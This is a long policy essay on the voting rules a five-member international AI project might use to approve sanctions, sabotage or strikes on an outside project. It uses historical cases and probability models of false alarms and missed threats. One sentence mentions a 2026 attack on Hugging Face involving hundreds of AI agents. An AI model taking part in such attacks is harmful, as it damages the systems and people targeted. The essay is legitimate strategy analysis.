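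The Commission adopted a report containing the veto ban on 30 December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In *1946*, a New York Herald Tribune dispatch, Kihss (1946) describes that day's debate. Baruch had said that only would-be violators wanted a veto, and Gromyko called such remarks "light-minded". But Gromyko agreed that inspectors could take some decisions by majority, and insisted on the veto only for sanctions. His legal objection, summarized in a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), was that the proposals amounted to revising the UN Charter. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto the plan.

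Keeping the veto probably would not have saved the plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* points out that in August 1945 Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Still, the episode suggests that a state that expects to be regularly outvoted won't join a body that can punish it by majority vote. The ban on vetoes would also have applied only to states that had signed the treaty, so it would have given them no authority over a state that stayed out.

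### The vote on Cuba

In October 1962 the United States obtained a vote of this kind for a naval operation. On the 22nd, President Kennedy announced that the navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. He called it a quarantine because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. The Council of the Organization of American States (OAS) met the next day under the Rio Treaty of 1947, which allows measures up to armed force if two thirds of its parties agree that a situation endangers the peace of the Americas.

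Nineteen governments voted in favour and none against. Uruguay abstained because its delegate had no instructions, and changed its vote to yes a day later. Bolivia, Brazil and Mexico supported the resolution as a whole but abstained on a passage that might have justified an invasion. Kennedy signed the formal order that evening, and the quarantine took effect on the morning of 24 October.

So a group four times the size of the joint project gave its permission in a day. But Kennedy and his advisers had spent most of a week debating in secret, and he had announced the operation on television before the other governments voted. They could either approve his plan or publicly abandon him during a nuclear crisis. The vote also does not show how outvoted members would behave, because no government opposed the resolution.

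The Rio Treaty's voting rule would suit the five. Most measures adopted by a two-thirds vote bind every party, but no state has to use armed force without its own consent. The same rule in the joint project would let a majority authorize B's bombers without forcing C to open its runway.

The dispute afterwards was about whether the OAS could authorize the quarantine at all. Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids regional organizations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorization, and the Council had given none. The State Department's lawyers, led by Abram Chayes, argued that the OAS had only recommended force, that a recommendation was not enforcement action, and that the Council had in effect authorized the quarantine by letting it go ahead. They did not rest their case on self-defence. Critics such as the American lawyer Quincy Wright considered the quarantine an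 illegal use of force.

The argument from the Council's silence is particularly weak, because it treats acquiescence as authorization. The United States could have vetoed any resolution condemning the quarantine, so the absence of one is little evidence of what the other members thought. The five would have an even weaker case, since a joint project with members on several continents is not a regional organization.

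An earlier OAS vote shows that a two-thirds rule does not end bribery. In January 1962 the United States needed fourteen of the twenty-one votes to exclude Cuba's government from the organization. It got exactly fourteen, including Haiti's, reportedly after promising Haiti aid for an airport. Either side may pay for the deciding vote under a qualified majority, whereas under unanimity an outsider pays one member to vote no.

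### The return of sanctions on Iran

The Security Council avoided the veto in another way when it endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran in July 2015. Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions, but any state party to the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its promises. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief, which any permanent member could veto. Russia and China had therefore agreed in advance to a procedure, usually called snapback, in which their vetoes could not protect Iran.

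France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent the notification on 28 August 2025. They complained that Iran had enriched far more uranium than the deal allowed, and to much higher levels. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief failed, with four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions. A week later the Council voted by the same count to reject a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

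No veto was needed in the end, because neither resolution came near the nine votes required for adoption.

Russia and China said the notification had no legal effect. They argued that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and had broken the deal by keeping sanctions they had promised to lift in 2023. China also blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal from the deal in 2018. Both governments said they did not recognize the restored sanctions. In 2020 the United States had tried to start the process for restoring sanctions after leaving the deal, and thirteen of the Council's fifteen members refused to accept that it could.

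The five could adopt a similar rule, under which sanctions on an outside project would begin ten days after a member's complaint unless a majority voted to postpone them. D could no longer help the sixth state simply by asking for more time. But the Iranian case also shows that sanctions are weaker if large trading partners call them void, as D might do. They can also become hard to lift. Ending the restored UN sanctions on Iran requires a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. The five would do better to let sanctions expire after a few months unless a majority renewed them.

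### A committee for secret operations

Small groups are most useful when a leak would ruin the operation. In the spring of 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs of a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush declined in July, partly because American intelligence had little evidence of a wider weapons programme, and suggested diplomacy instead.

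Olmert then went to his security cabinet, a group of senior ministers. On 5 September it approved a strike, reportedly with one abstention, and left the timing and method to Olmert, Defence Minister Ehud Barak and Foreign Minister Tzipi Livni. The three gave the order the same day, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor that night. Israel admitted the attack only in 2018. It had stayed silent partly to let President Bashar al-Assad avoid retaliating, and he did not retaliate.

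Israel's cabinet decided whether to attack, and the committee of three decided when and how. The raid came only hours after the cabinet's vote, which left little time for anyone to warn Syria. The five could copy this by preparing an operation first and asking all five leaders for a decision on the day. That would preserve more of D's power to consent than giving the whole decision to a committee. But Israel's ministers all served the same country, and any retaliation would have fallen on that country as a whole. A committee drawn from A, B and E might approve an operation for which D alone would be punished.

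A small body can also be deadlocked, as the two-member Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose could be.

### Voting rules in plans for joint AI projects

The research organization Forethought has proposed the most specific voting rule for a joint AI project. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would found the project with eight allies and hold 52 per cent of the shares, which carry votes. The eight allies would hold 15 per cent between them, 10 per cent would go to countries that agree to stop training the most advanced models, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Companies could buy shares but could not vote.

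A simple majority would decide most questions, and the United States could reach one alone. Major decisions would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine), though the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. The treaty's list of major decisions includes enforcing the project's agreements and deciding whether a non-member is "in good standing". Countries not in good standing would be cut out of all AI-related trade, so the plan has a voting rule for sanctions against outsiders.

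Under the appendix's version, if every share carried a vote, the United States and its eight allies would together have 67 per cent, barely enough to impose the trade ban. But if companies bought all the shares for sale, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or about 68 per cent. It could then impose the ban on its own. The treaty could prevent this by fixing the American vote at 52 per cent or by keeping the requirement for six founders.

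Forethought gives no procedure for sabotaging or bombing an outside project. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's own data centres, but these are meant to stop the United States from taking the project over. Forethought does suggest that some countries could threaten cyberattacks or strikes if the United States built such a system alone, to persuade it to share control.

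*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure facility that would be the only place allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would deny AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that did not join, but the proposal has no voting rule for imposing this sanction. It also leaves aside how to enforce its ban on large training runs elsewhere, which is a serious gap because the facility's monopoly depends on that ban.

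A plan for middle powers, states with influence but little chance of winning an AI race, deals more directly with outsiders. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population. Members would define forbidden kinds of AI research in advance and attach a penalty to each, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. They would impose the penalties together, so that the target could not easily retaliate against just one of them. In extreme cases, members could also claim a right of self-defence against research they had agreed to treat as equivalent to an armed attack. This plan would face the same difficulties with binding a state that never signed.

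If an alliance fixes the penalties beforehand, each state gives most of its consent when it joins. Somebody still has to decide whether an outsider has broken the rule, and A and D disagree about this in the five-member case.

### A graded rule for the five members

The five could choose a different rule for each kind of action. For example, sanctions could need three of the five votes, a committee of three could decide on sabotage, and strikes could need everyone's consent. The rules would differ because sanctions are public and reversible, sabotage depends on secrecy, and a strike may start a war that can't be undone. Some advocates of multi-sovereign deterrence similarly want broader agreement for heavier penalties. But they would let about 30 per cent of members switch off a dangerous project's computers remotely, since a low threshold makes it hard for a coalition to shield the project.

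A and B would have to sit on the committee, because A has the evidence and B would carry out the operation. C, D and E could elect the third member. If any two votes were enough, A and B could approve their own plan, so approval should require the elected member's vote and one of theirs. The elected member's government would still have a veto, but the sixth state would have trouble exploiting it if the committee's membership were secret.

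The committee would probably have to meet before the vote on sanctions. If the five publicly sanctioned the outside project in the first week, those running it would expect sabotage in the second and guard against it. But if the sabotage came first and the sixth state discovered it, D's vote on sanctions would come too late to keep D out of the dispute.

The members would also have to agree where sabotage ends and a strike begins. Cutting the power to a data centre, for example, might also cut it to a hospital. The rule should depend on the expected harm rather than the method, because otherwise B could avoid a unanimous vote by using a cyberattack to cause the same damage as a bomb. Any operation likely to kill people or do serious damage outside the project would need all five votes.

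### Outvoted members who still face retaliation

Sanctions are the easiest case because money can make up for most of the losses. As under unanimity, the members who gain can compensate D, but a majority that does not need D's vote has less reason to do so.

Suppose that sanctions are worth 3 to each of the five members, and that the sixth state retaliates only against D's exports, costing D 20. The other four may vote for the sanctions, although the group as a whole loses 5. If the rules required them to compensate D in full, each would pay 4.25 and end up 1.25 worse off, so they would vote no. Compulsory compensation would therefore make the majority consider D's losses before it voted. The five would have to agree to this when they founded the project, because D has little to bargain with once it has been outvoted. They would also need a way to check D's figures, since D would have a reason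 to exaggerate its losses.

Compensation is harder to arrange when the action is sabotage. D may not know that the operation took place, and a payment labelled as compensation for it would reveal to the sixth state who was responsible. The members could avoid this by insuring one another against any hostile act by the host of an outside project, whatever had provoked it. D would then be paid without anyone admitting to the sabotage, but it would have had no chance to move its staff or protect its computers before the retaliation. The elected member of the committee could be required to speak for whichever member was most exposed, but if that was D, the elected member might have to do so without telling D.

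Payments cannot make up for people killed by a missile, which is the best reason for keeping unanimity for strikes. D and E could not be outvoted on a bombing, although they might still be attacked if B ignored the rule and struck alone. They would have less protection against a committee that tried to get around their veto. If D blocked a strike on the outside project's data centre, A and B could ask the committee the next day to approve sabotage of the same building. The five could forbid this, but they would lose an option that D might have accepted instead of bombing.

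## The view that no one should authorize such action

On this last view, nobody should have the power to approve an attack on the outside project, whereas every earlier rule gives somebody that power. The joint project's charter would not create a strike committee or a voting rule for sabotage, and ideally each member would promise not to attack outside projects or help anyone who did. The five members could still vote on sanctions and defend themselves if the sixth state attacked them.

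### How a procedure could invite its own use

Suppose the five set up a secret committee on sabotage. Its staff watch outside projects, keep a list of targets and work out how to reach each one, while B trains the crews. When A's report arrives, a plan is ready. The leaders then spend less time on whether to attack a country they are at peace with, and more on whether the report meets conditions they agreed years ago. D's prime minister would never have proposed an attack, but she now has to explain why she is blocking one.

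A procedure also makes possible attacks that no member would carry out alone. B may not want to take sole blame for a strike, but a joint decision would spread the blame among five governments.

The usual historical warning is 1914. Germany's only plan for a war with Russia began with an attack on France through Belgium. On 1 August the Kaiser briefly hoped that Britain would keep France neutral and wanted to send the whole army east, but his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. Historians disagree about how far such plans caused the war, since several governments had already chosen to risk one. NATO is a counterexample. Its members have had a procedure for collective defence since 1949 and have invoked it once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But NATO's procedure starts with an attack on a member, which is rare,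 whereas the five would have reason to convene their committee whenever an outsider made quick progress.

Convening the committee could itself be dangerous. If the sixth state learned of the meeting, it might expect an attack within days and strike first.

### Reasons to hide

Outsiders could also learn from a published procedure what to conceal. Hendrycks and Khoja think the data centres used for the most advanced AI are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. But a developer can spread its work over several sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini across more than one data centre.

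Inspections would probably suffer most, because an inspector who can identify a dangerous data centre can also give an air force its location. In January 1999 American officials admitted that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying on Saddam Hussein's government. If the five had a strike committee, the sixth state would have good reason to refuse their inspectors. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is already harder to observe reliably than MAIM's proponents admit. More concealment would make A's next report even less certain than this one.

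### RAND's objections to MAIM

Three researchers at RAND, an American research organization, made several of these objections in March 2025, soon after Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed MAIM. Their commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), dealt with the United States and China. According to Mazarr's later summary in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, it argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argued that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking, and that the threat of attack might not slow a rival down, since a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then prevent the attack.

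The three also argued, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. They worried most that intense mutual monitoring, with so much room for misunderstanding, would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The argument about hundreds of targets applies poorly to the five-member case, where the outside project may depend on one main data centre in a state without nuclear weapons. The argument about cost is also overstated, because a state that halts voluntarily keeps its chips and staff. But the lack of a clear threshold is a problem whoever the outsider is.

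The RAND researchers called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the researchers mistake self-defence for aggression, and that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act. They may be right about a government that openly wants to dominate the others, but A's report does not show that the sixth state does.

### Riding it out

If the five will not stop the outside project by force, they need a way to live with its success. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) offers the most developed answer. Mueller also co-wrote the RAND commentary. The strategy's name comes from the Cold War, when strategists said that a nuclear force could "ride out" an attack if enough of it would survive to retaliate.

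Frelinger and Mueller worry about an all-out race in which each state expects that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend that the United States harden its AI ecosystem, so that an attack would do less damage, and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons as rivals develop them. A rival would then gain less by attacking first or by being first to develop a new weapon.

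Frelinger and Mueller's strategy is meant to protect American progress in AI and keep leaders' options open whatever course the technology takes, not to win the race or slow it down. A state that can survive a rival's success has less reason to sabotage the rival or take risks to finish first. Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. By the late 1960s, for example, both superpowers had missiles in submarines and hardened silos, so neither had to fire in a panic for fear of losing everything.

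Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is separate from Rideout. Under it, the United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he adds better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. Data centres would need to be hidden, dispersed, defended and backed up. Society as a whole would need stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and practice in working while systems are down.

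This view depends heavily on progress being gradual. If superintelligence arrives through many uneven steps, as Mazarr expects, no single moment will give one state permanent control, and the main danger will be a series of separate emergencies. The July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which involved nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models, looks like one of these emergencies, but it doesn't rule out a sudden jump later.

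A would object that resilience protects better against domination than against loss of control, because hardened data centres and spare power stations might do nothing against a superintelligence that nobody could contain. A would also object that resilience takes years to build, while A has three weeks.

Mazarr's plan has a tension too. He wants Washington to know as much as possible about Chinese AI programmes, but Washington would know less if China followed his advice on hiding and dispersal. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening can also look belligerent, but the five could lessen that suspicion by still letting foreign inspectors in.

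### How Beijing might read a procedure

Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, published an editorial against the CNAS report. The editorial stressed how many people move between CNAS and the US government, and warned that ideas like the report's could become official policy. It predicted that the global digital order would collapse once governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat, and called for open international cooperation on AI.

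An editorial is not a government statement, and Global Times is often harsher than Chinese diplomats. Still, a treaty in which five states set up a strike committee would be much harder for Beijing to dismiss than a think tank's recommendation.

### Negotiated restraint

The alternative to threats is a bargain. Wildeford and Delaney sketch one in which the United States gives up some AI development in return for a slowdown on both sides, because war with China would be worse. The two governments are not negotiating anything so ambitious, but they have begun to talk.

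During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russian state media. A Taiwanese news report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round.

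Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement about nuclear weapons in 2024. Neither agreement would prevent a strike on a data centre, since a human could order one. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. On the day of the meeting, Trump told the region's leaders that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global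 AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Another EconoTimes report, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), pointed out that public statements as of 17 November did not say who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, from the US government-funded broadcaster VOA, collects experts' guesses about what would trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He thought both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

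None of this would give A what it needs. Bessent has described a way for each side to warn the other about serious incidents, which would not cover a training run that is going well. The five would want something different, such as a right to ask the sixth state about a suspicious project and a deadline for its answer.

Smaller states such as D and E have no place in the US-China talks. In September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Union proposed that the UN consider a body to set standards for AI, verify compliance and convene states when systems cross certain thresholds. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, notes that neither the United States nor China signed.

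### The frightened state

The main reply to this view is that members could still attack if the alliance refused to write a procedure. If A cannot ask for a vote, it can call B, and the two can attack without telling the others. No rule would set a minimum standard of evidence or give D a chance to object. Hendrycks and Khoja call this default "unstructured preemption".

A frightened state may ignore a procedure for getting its allies' consent. In October 1956 Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel to attack Egypt, which had nationalized the Suez Canal. As NATO members they had promised to consult their allies about threats to their security, but they hid the plan from the United States because they expected it to object. The United States then refused to support the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. So a state that expects its allies to refuse may not ask them, and allies need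 no special procedure to punish an attack they did not approve.

A procedure therefore prevents a lone attack only if the member would ask for approval and accept a refusal. B might do so if it valued the partnership enough, or if C shared intelligence at the meeting showing that the training run was failing. A procedure can also lead to attacks that no member would have made alone. Suppose that, without a procedure, a member would strike alone in one of every ten alarms like A's. A procedure could prevent at most that one attack. If it also led the group to approve two others, the five members would carry out at least two attacks instead of one. That might still be the better outcome if both targets were truly dangerous.

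The risk that one member will attack alone probably depends on how hard the target can hit back. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, neither of which had nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union each considered attacking China's nuclear programme and held back, as the United States did over North Korea in 1994. These are only a few cases, and they differed in other ways, but they suggest that the lone attacks an authorization procedure could prevent are most likely when the outsider is weak. Against a nuclear-armed state, fear of retaliation may already restrain most members, and a procedure that spread the blame could weaken that restraint.

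Crisis exercises could test part of this disagreement. Researchers could give the same report to many teams, let half of them use an agreed procedure for authorizing an attack, and count the lone and joint attacks in each group. The case for a procedure would be weaker if teams with one attacked more often without choosing their targets any better, and stronger if teams without one kept splitting up and attacking alone. Players do not face real retaliation, so both sides could discount a result they disliked. Evidence from real alliances would be harder to discount, such as outsiders moving their work or expelling inspectors after an alliance adopted a procedure, or a member secretly preparing a strike because its alliance had none.

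The five could also adopt a duty to consult one another, with no power to approve an attack. A would have to bring its report to the others before acting, and they could question it, offer sanctions or approach the sixth state together. This would partly address the worry about lone attacks without creating a committee to plan attacks. But if B left the meeting still convinced that it had three weeks to prevent a catastrophe, its partners could only threaten to punish it afterwards for striking.

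## False alarms, missed threats and delay under different voting rules

B may be wrong about the catastrophe, or D may be wrong to dismiss it. One government's false alarm is enough to start an attack if any member may act alone, and one government's complacency is enough to prevent an attack if every member must agree. We can calculate the size of both effects with elementary probability.

### From one member's errors to the group's

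Suppose each of n members studies the evidence separately and votes yes with probability q, and the group acts if at least k of them vote yes. The chance that one particular set of j members votes yes while the rest vote no is q^j × (1 − q)^(n−j). There are C(n, j) such sets, which is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Adding up every case from k yes votes to n gives the chance that the group acts:

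P(action) = Σ C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n−j), for j from k to n

The formula has to be used twice, because q depends on whether the project is dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of the five members votes to act against a harmless project 10 per cent of the time and against a dangerous one 80 per cent of the time.

If any one member may act, the group leaves a harmless project alone only when all five vote no. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the group attacks 41 per cent of harmless projects. It misses a dangerous project only when all five overlook it, which has a chance of 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent. If all five must agree, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. But the chance that all five recognize a dangerous project is only 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, so the group misses 67 per cent of dangerous projects.

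If at least three of five members must agree, the alliance acts when three, four or five vote yes. For a harmless project, the chances of exactly three, four and five yes votes are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, so the false alarm rate is about 0.9 per cent. For a dangerous project, the chances are 0.205, 0.410 and 0.328, so the alliance acts 94.2 per cent of the time and misses the threat 5.8 per cent of the time. Both error rates are lower than if one chosen member decided for everyone, which would give 10 per cent false alarms and 20 per cent missed threats.

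Most alarms are probably false. Suppose 1,000 projects reach a vote, of which 50 are dangerous and 950 are harmless. If any member may act alone, the group attacks 389 harmless projects and misses almost none of the dangerous ones. If three of the five members must agree, it attacks 8 harmless projects and misses 3 dangerous ones. If all five must agree, it attacks almost no harmless projects but misses 34 dangerous ones.

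To choose between the rules, the members also have to say how bad each error is. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed threat cost R. The expected loss per project is 0.95 × the false-alarm rate + 0.05 × the miss rate × R, which gives:

- any one member: 0.3890 + 0.000016R
- three of five: 0.0081 + 0.0029R
- all five: 0.00001 + 0.0336R

Three of five has the lowest expected loss of these three rules when R is between about 0.26 and about 132. Above that range, the first rule does best. Unanimity does best only below it, when attacking a harmless project is at least nearly four times as bad as missing a dangerous one.

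That range is wide partly because the comparison leaves out the rules that need two or four votes. The range for three votes is narrower when all five rules are compared.

| Yes votes needed | Harmless projects attacked | Dangerous projects missed | Lowest expected loss if a missed threat costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% | more than 974 times a false alarm |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% | 27 to 974 times |
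| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 0.75 to 27 times |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% | 0.02 to 0.75 times |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% | less than 0.02 times |

Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will put R in the hundreds or higher, and on these numbers should want one or two votes to be enough. But a mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed state could kill millions of people, which would lower R. R also has to account for the losses from a justified attack and the chance that it would fail.

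The estimate that 5 per cent of projects reaching a vote are dangerous matters as much as the costs. If half were dangerous, the three-of-five rule would beat the other two listed rules only while R was between about 0.014 and 7. So A and D could agree entirely about costs and still want different rules because they disagree about how common dangerous projects are.

### The unilateralist's curse

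Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what goes wrong when any one member may act. In their model, each agent is unselfish, estimates an action's value with an unbiased random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single agent wrongly acts about 16 per cent of the time. With five agents, the chance that at least one acts is 58 per cent. A majority vote among the same five would wrongly approve the action about 3 per cent of the time.

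No agent in the model is reckless, but the action goes ahead because the agent with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone, and that estimate is usually too high. A veto causes the reverse problem because it lets the most pessimistic agent decide. Bostrom and his co-authors give the Security Council's permanent members as an example.

They suggest several remedies. Agents can pool their evidence, though people often still disagree after doing so. Agents who cannot communicate can ask what they would believe if everyone else had reached a lower estimate. In one version of the model, each of four agents should act only if its own estimate is at least 1, rather than just above zero. The five-member example shows why. A's alarm raises the chance that the project is dangerous from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent. If A then learned that the other four had each judged the project harmless,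 the chance would fall to 0.1 per cent, but A would not learn this if it attacked without consulting them.

The remedy closest to a decision rule for the joint project is a majority vote among those able to act. In a simulation by Bostrom and colleagues, it does almost as well as knowing the truth. But they see a difficulty in deciding who should vote. Some agents may be unable to act because they decided long ago that such actions were a bad idea and never developed the means. If only members with bombers could vote on a strike, E would lose its vote because it had decided not to buy any. Bostrom and colleagues also consider excluding a state that intends to act whatever the result, because it would influence the others without giving anything up. That would be a good reason to exclude B if it had already told its crews to prepare for takeoff.

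The usual objection, that many good things began with somebody who ignored the majority, is fair for leaks and inventions but weaker for bombing. Other people can ignore a bad invention, but nobody can undo a strike, and B's partners may suffer the retaliation. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history may seem to support the objection, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to them, emphasizes this concession.

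### When five votes come from one source

The low error rates for three of five depend on the members making mistakes independently. In the five-member case they may not, because all of them are reading A's report. If the other four simply trust it, the alliance has A's own error rates under every voting rule, attacking 10 per cent of harmless projects and missing 20 per cent of dangerous ones. Even a unanimous vote is then no stronger evidence than A's report alone.

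Suppose instead that the members all follow a single report half of the time and judge independently the other half. A three-of-five majority then gives 5.4 per cent false alarms and 12.9 per cent missed threats, while unanimity gives 5.0 per cent and 43.6 per cent. Unanimity made false alarms extremely unlikely when members always judged independently, but here it produces only slightly fewer than a majority does and still misses far more dangerous projects. The values of R at which one rule overtakes another do not change, because the shared errors add the same amount to every rule's loss.

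The American intelligence failure over Iraq shows how reports from a few sources can be mistaken for wide corroboration. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the case on biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories. German intelligence passed on about a hundred reports from him but did not let American intelligence officers question him before the war. The commission that investigated the failure, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, found in 2005 that repetition in the president's daily briefings had made very few sources look like many corroborating reports. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

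A's informant is in a similar position. The other four members cannot question him, and if A has also shared his reports with B's intelligence service, B's agreement may only look like confirmation. The members could reduce this risk by counting only the services whose evidence did not all come through A.

Counting votes can also hide who knows most. When Iraq tried to buy aluminium tubes, most of the US agencies thought the tubes were for uranium centrifuges. The Energy Department's experts, who knew more about centrifuges than anyone else in the government, thought the tubes were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with them, and the minority was right. A joint project could give extra weight to members with relevant expertise, but A would surely claim to have that expertise.

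Western intelligence agencies had earlier made the opposite error about Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret nuclear programme that the agencies had badly underestimated. The analysts of 2002 remembered this and were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. A missed threat therefore makes the next false alarm more likely.

### Voting yes because the others did

The calculations also assume that members vote honestly. Under unanimity, a member who cares only about getting the right answer may have a reason not to. D's vote matters only if the other four all vote yes, because a single no blocks the operation. If those four voted honestly, the project is about 98 per cent likely to be dangerous, even after counting D's own evidence that it is harmless. So D might sensibly vote yes despite that evidence. But the others can reason in the same way, and then their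 yes votes are much weaker evidence of danger than D assumed.

In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) found that a unanimity rule for juries can lead to high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that larger juries may even convict innocent people more often.

Their reasoning applies to the five members. If all five agree that a missed threat is ten times as bad as a false alarm, then in equilibrium under unanimity, a member whose own evidence suggests the project is harmless still votes yes 47 per cent of the time. At that rate, yes votes from the other four are just strong enough evidence of danger to leave the member indifferent between voting yes and no. The group then attacks 3.9 per cent of harmless projects and misses 43 per cent of dangerous ones. When only three of the five must agree, and they weigh the two errors the same way, no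 member gains by voting against their own evidence, so the rates stay at 0.9 and 5.8 per cent. Unanimity now produces more false alarms and more missed threats than majority rule.

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people behave like this. They put subjects into groups of three or six and had each group guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. One jar held seven red balls and three blue, the other seven blue and three red. Each subject privately drew one ball and then voted. Some groups decided by majority, while others chose the mostly red jar only if every member voted for it. Each member earned 50 cents if the group's decision was correct and 5 cents if it was wrong.

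Under unanimity, subjects who had drawn a blue ball voted red, against their own evidence, 36 per cent of the time in groups of three and 48 per cent in groups of six. The theory, which assumes that voters calculate perfectly, predicted 31 and 65 per cent. The group results fitted the theory less well. Groups made the mistake that corresponds to convicting an innocent person less often under unanimity than under majority rule, the reverse of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted.

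In some rounds the subjects took a straw poll first, and most of them revealed what they had drawn. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds communication and mistrials to the theoretical model, and unanimity then performs much better. A failed vote among the five could work like a mistrial if they met again the next day with better evidence, but the outside project would keep training in the meantime.

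The order of voting may also matter. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared juries whose members voted at the same time with juries whose members voted one after another, and found significant differences in behaviour. If A speaks first, the others may follow it or react against it. The five governments could each write down how likely they think the danger is before anyone speaks.

I would not expect this kind of subtle reasoning to be the main problem in a real crisis.

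Fear for its exports makes D's cabinet more likely to vote no, whatever it believes about the project. Its written estimate would at least let the other members see whether it disagreed with them about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

### How well can anyone observe an AI project?

A detection rate of 80 per cent may be too generous. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses a figure of about 90 per cent for nuclear safeguards, based on assessments by the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the agency's inspectors work under a treaty and look for particular materials that are hard to make, while A has only an informant.

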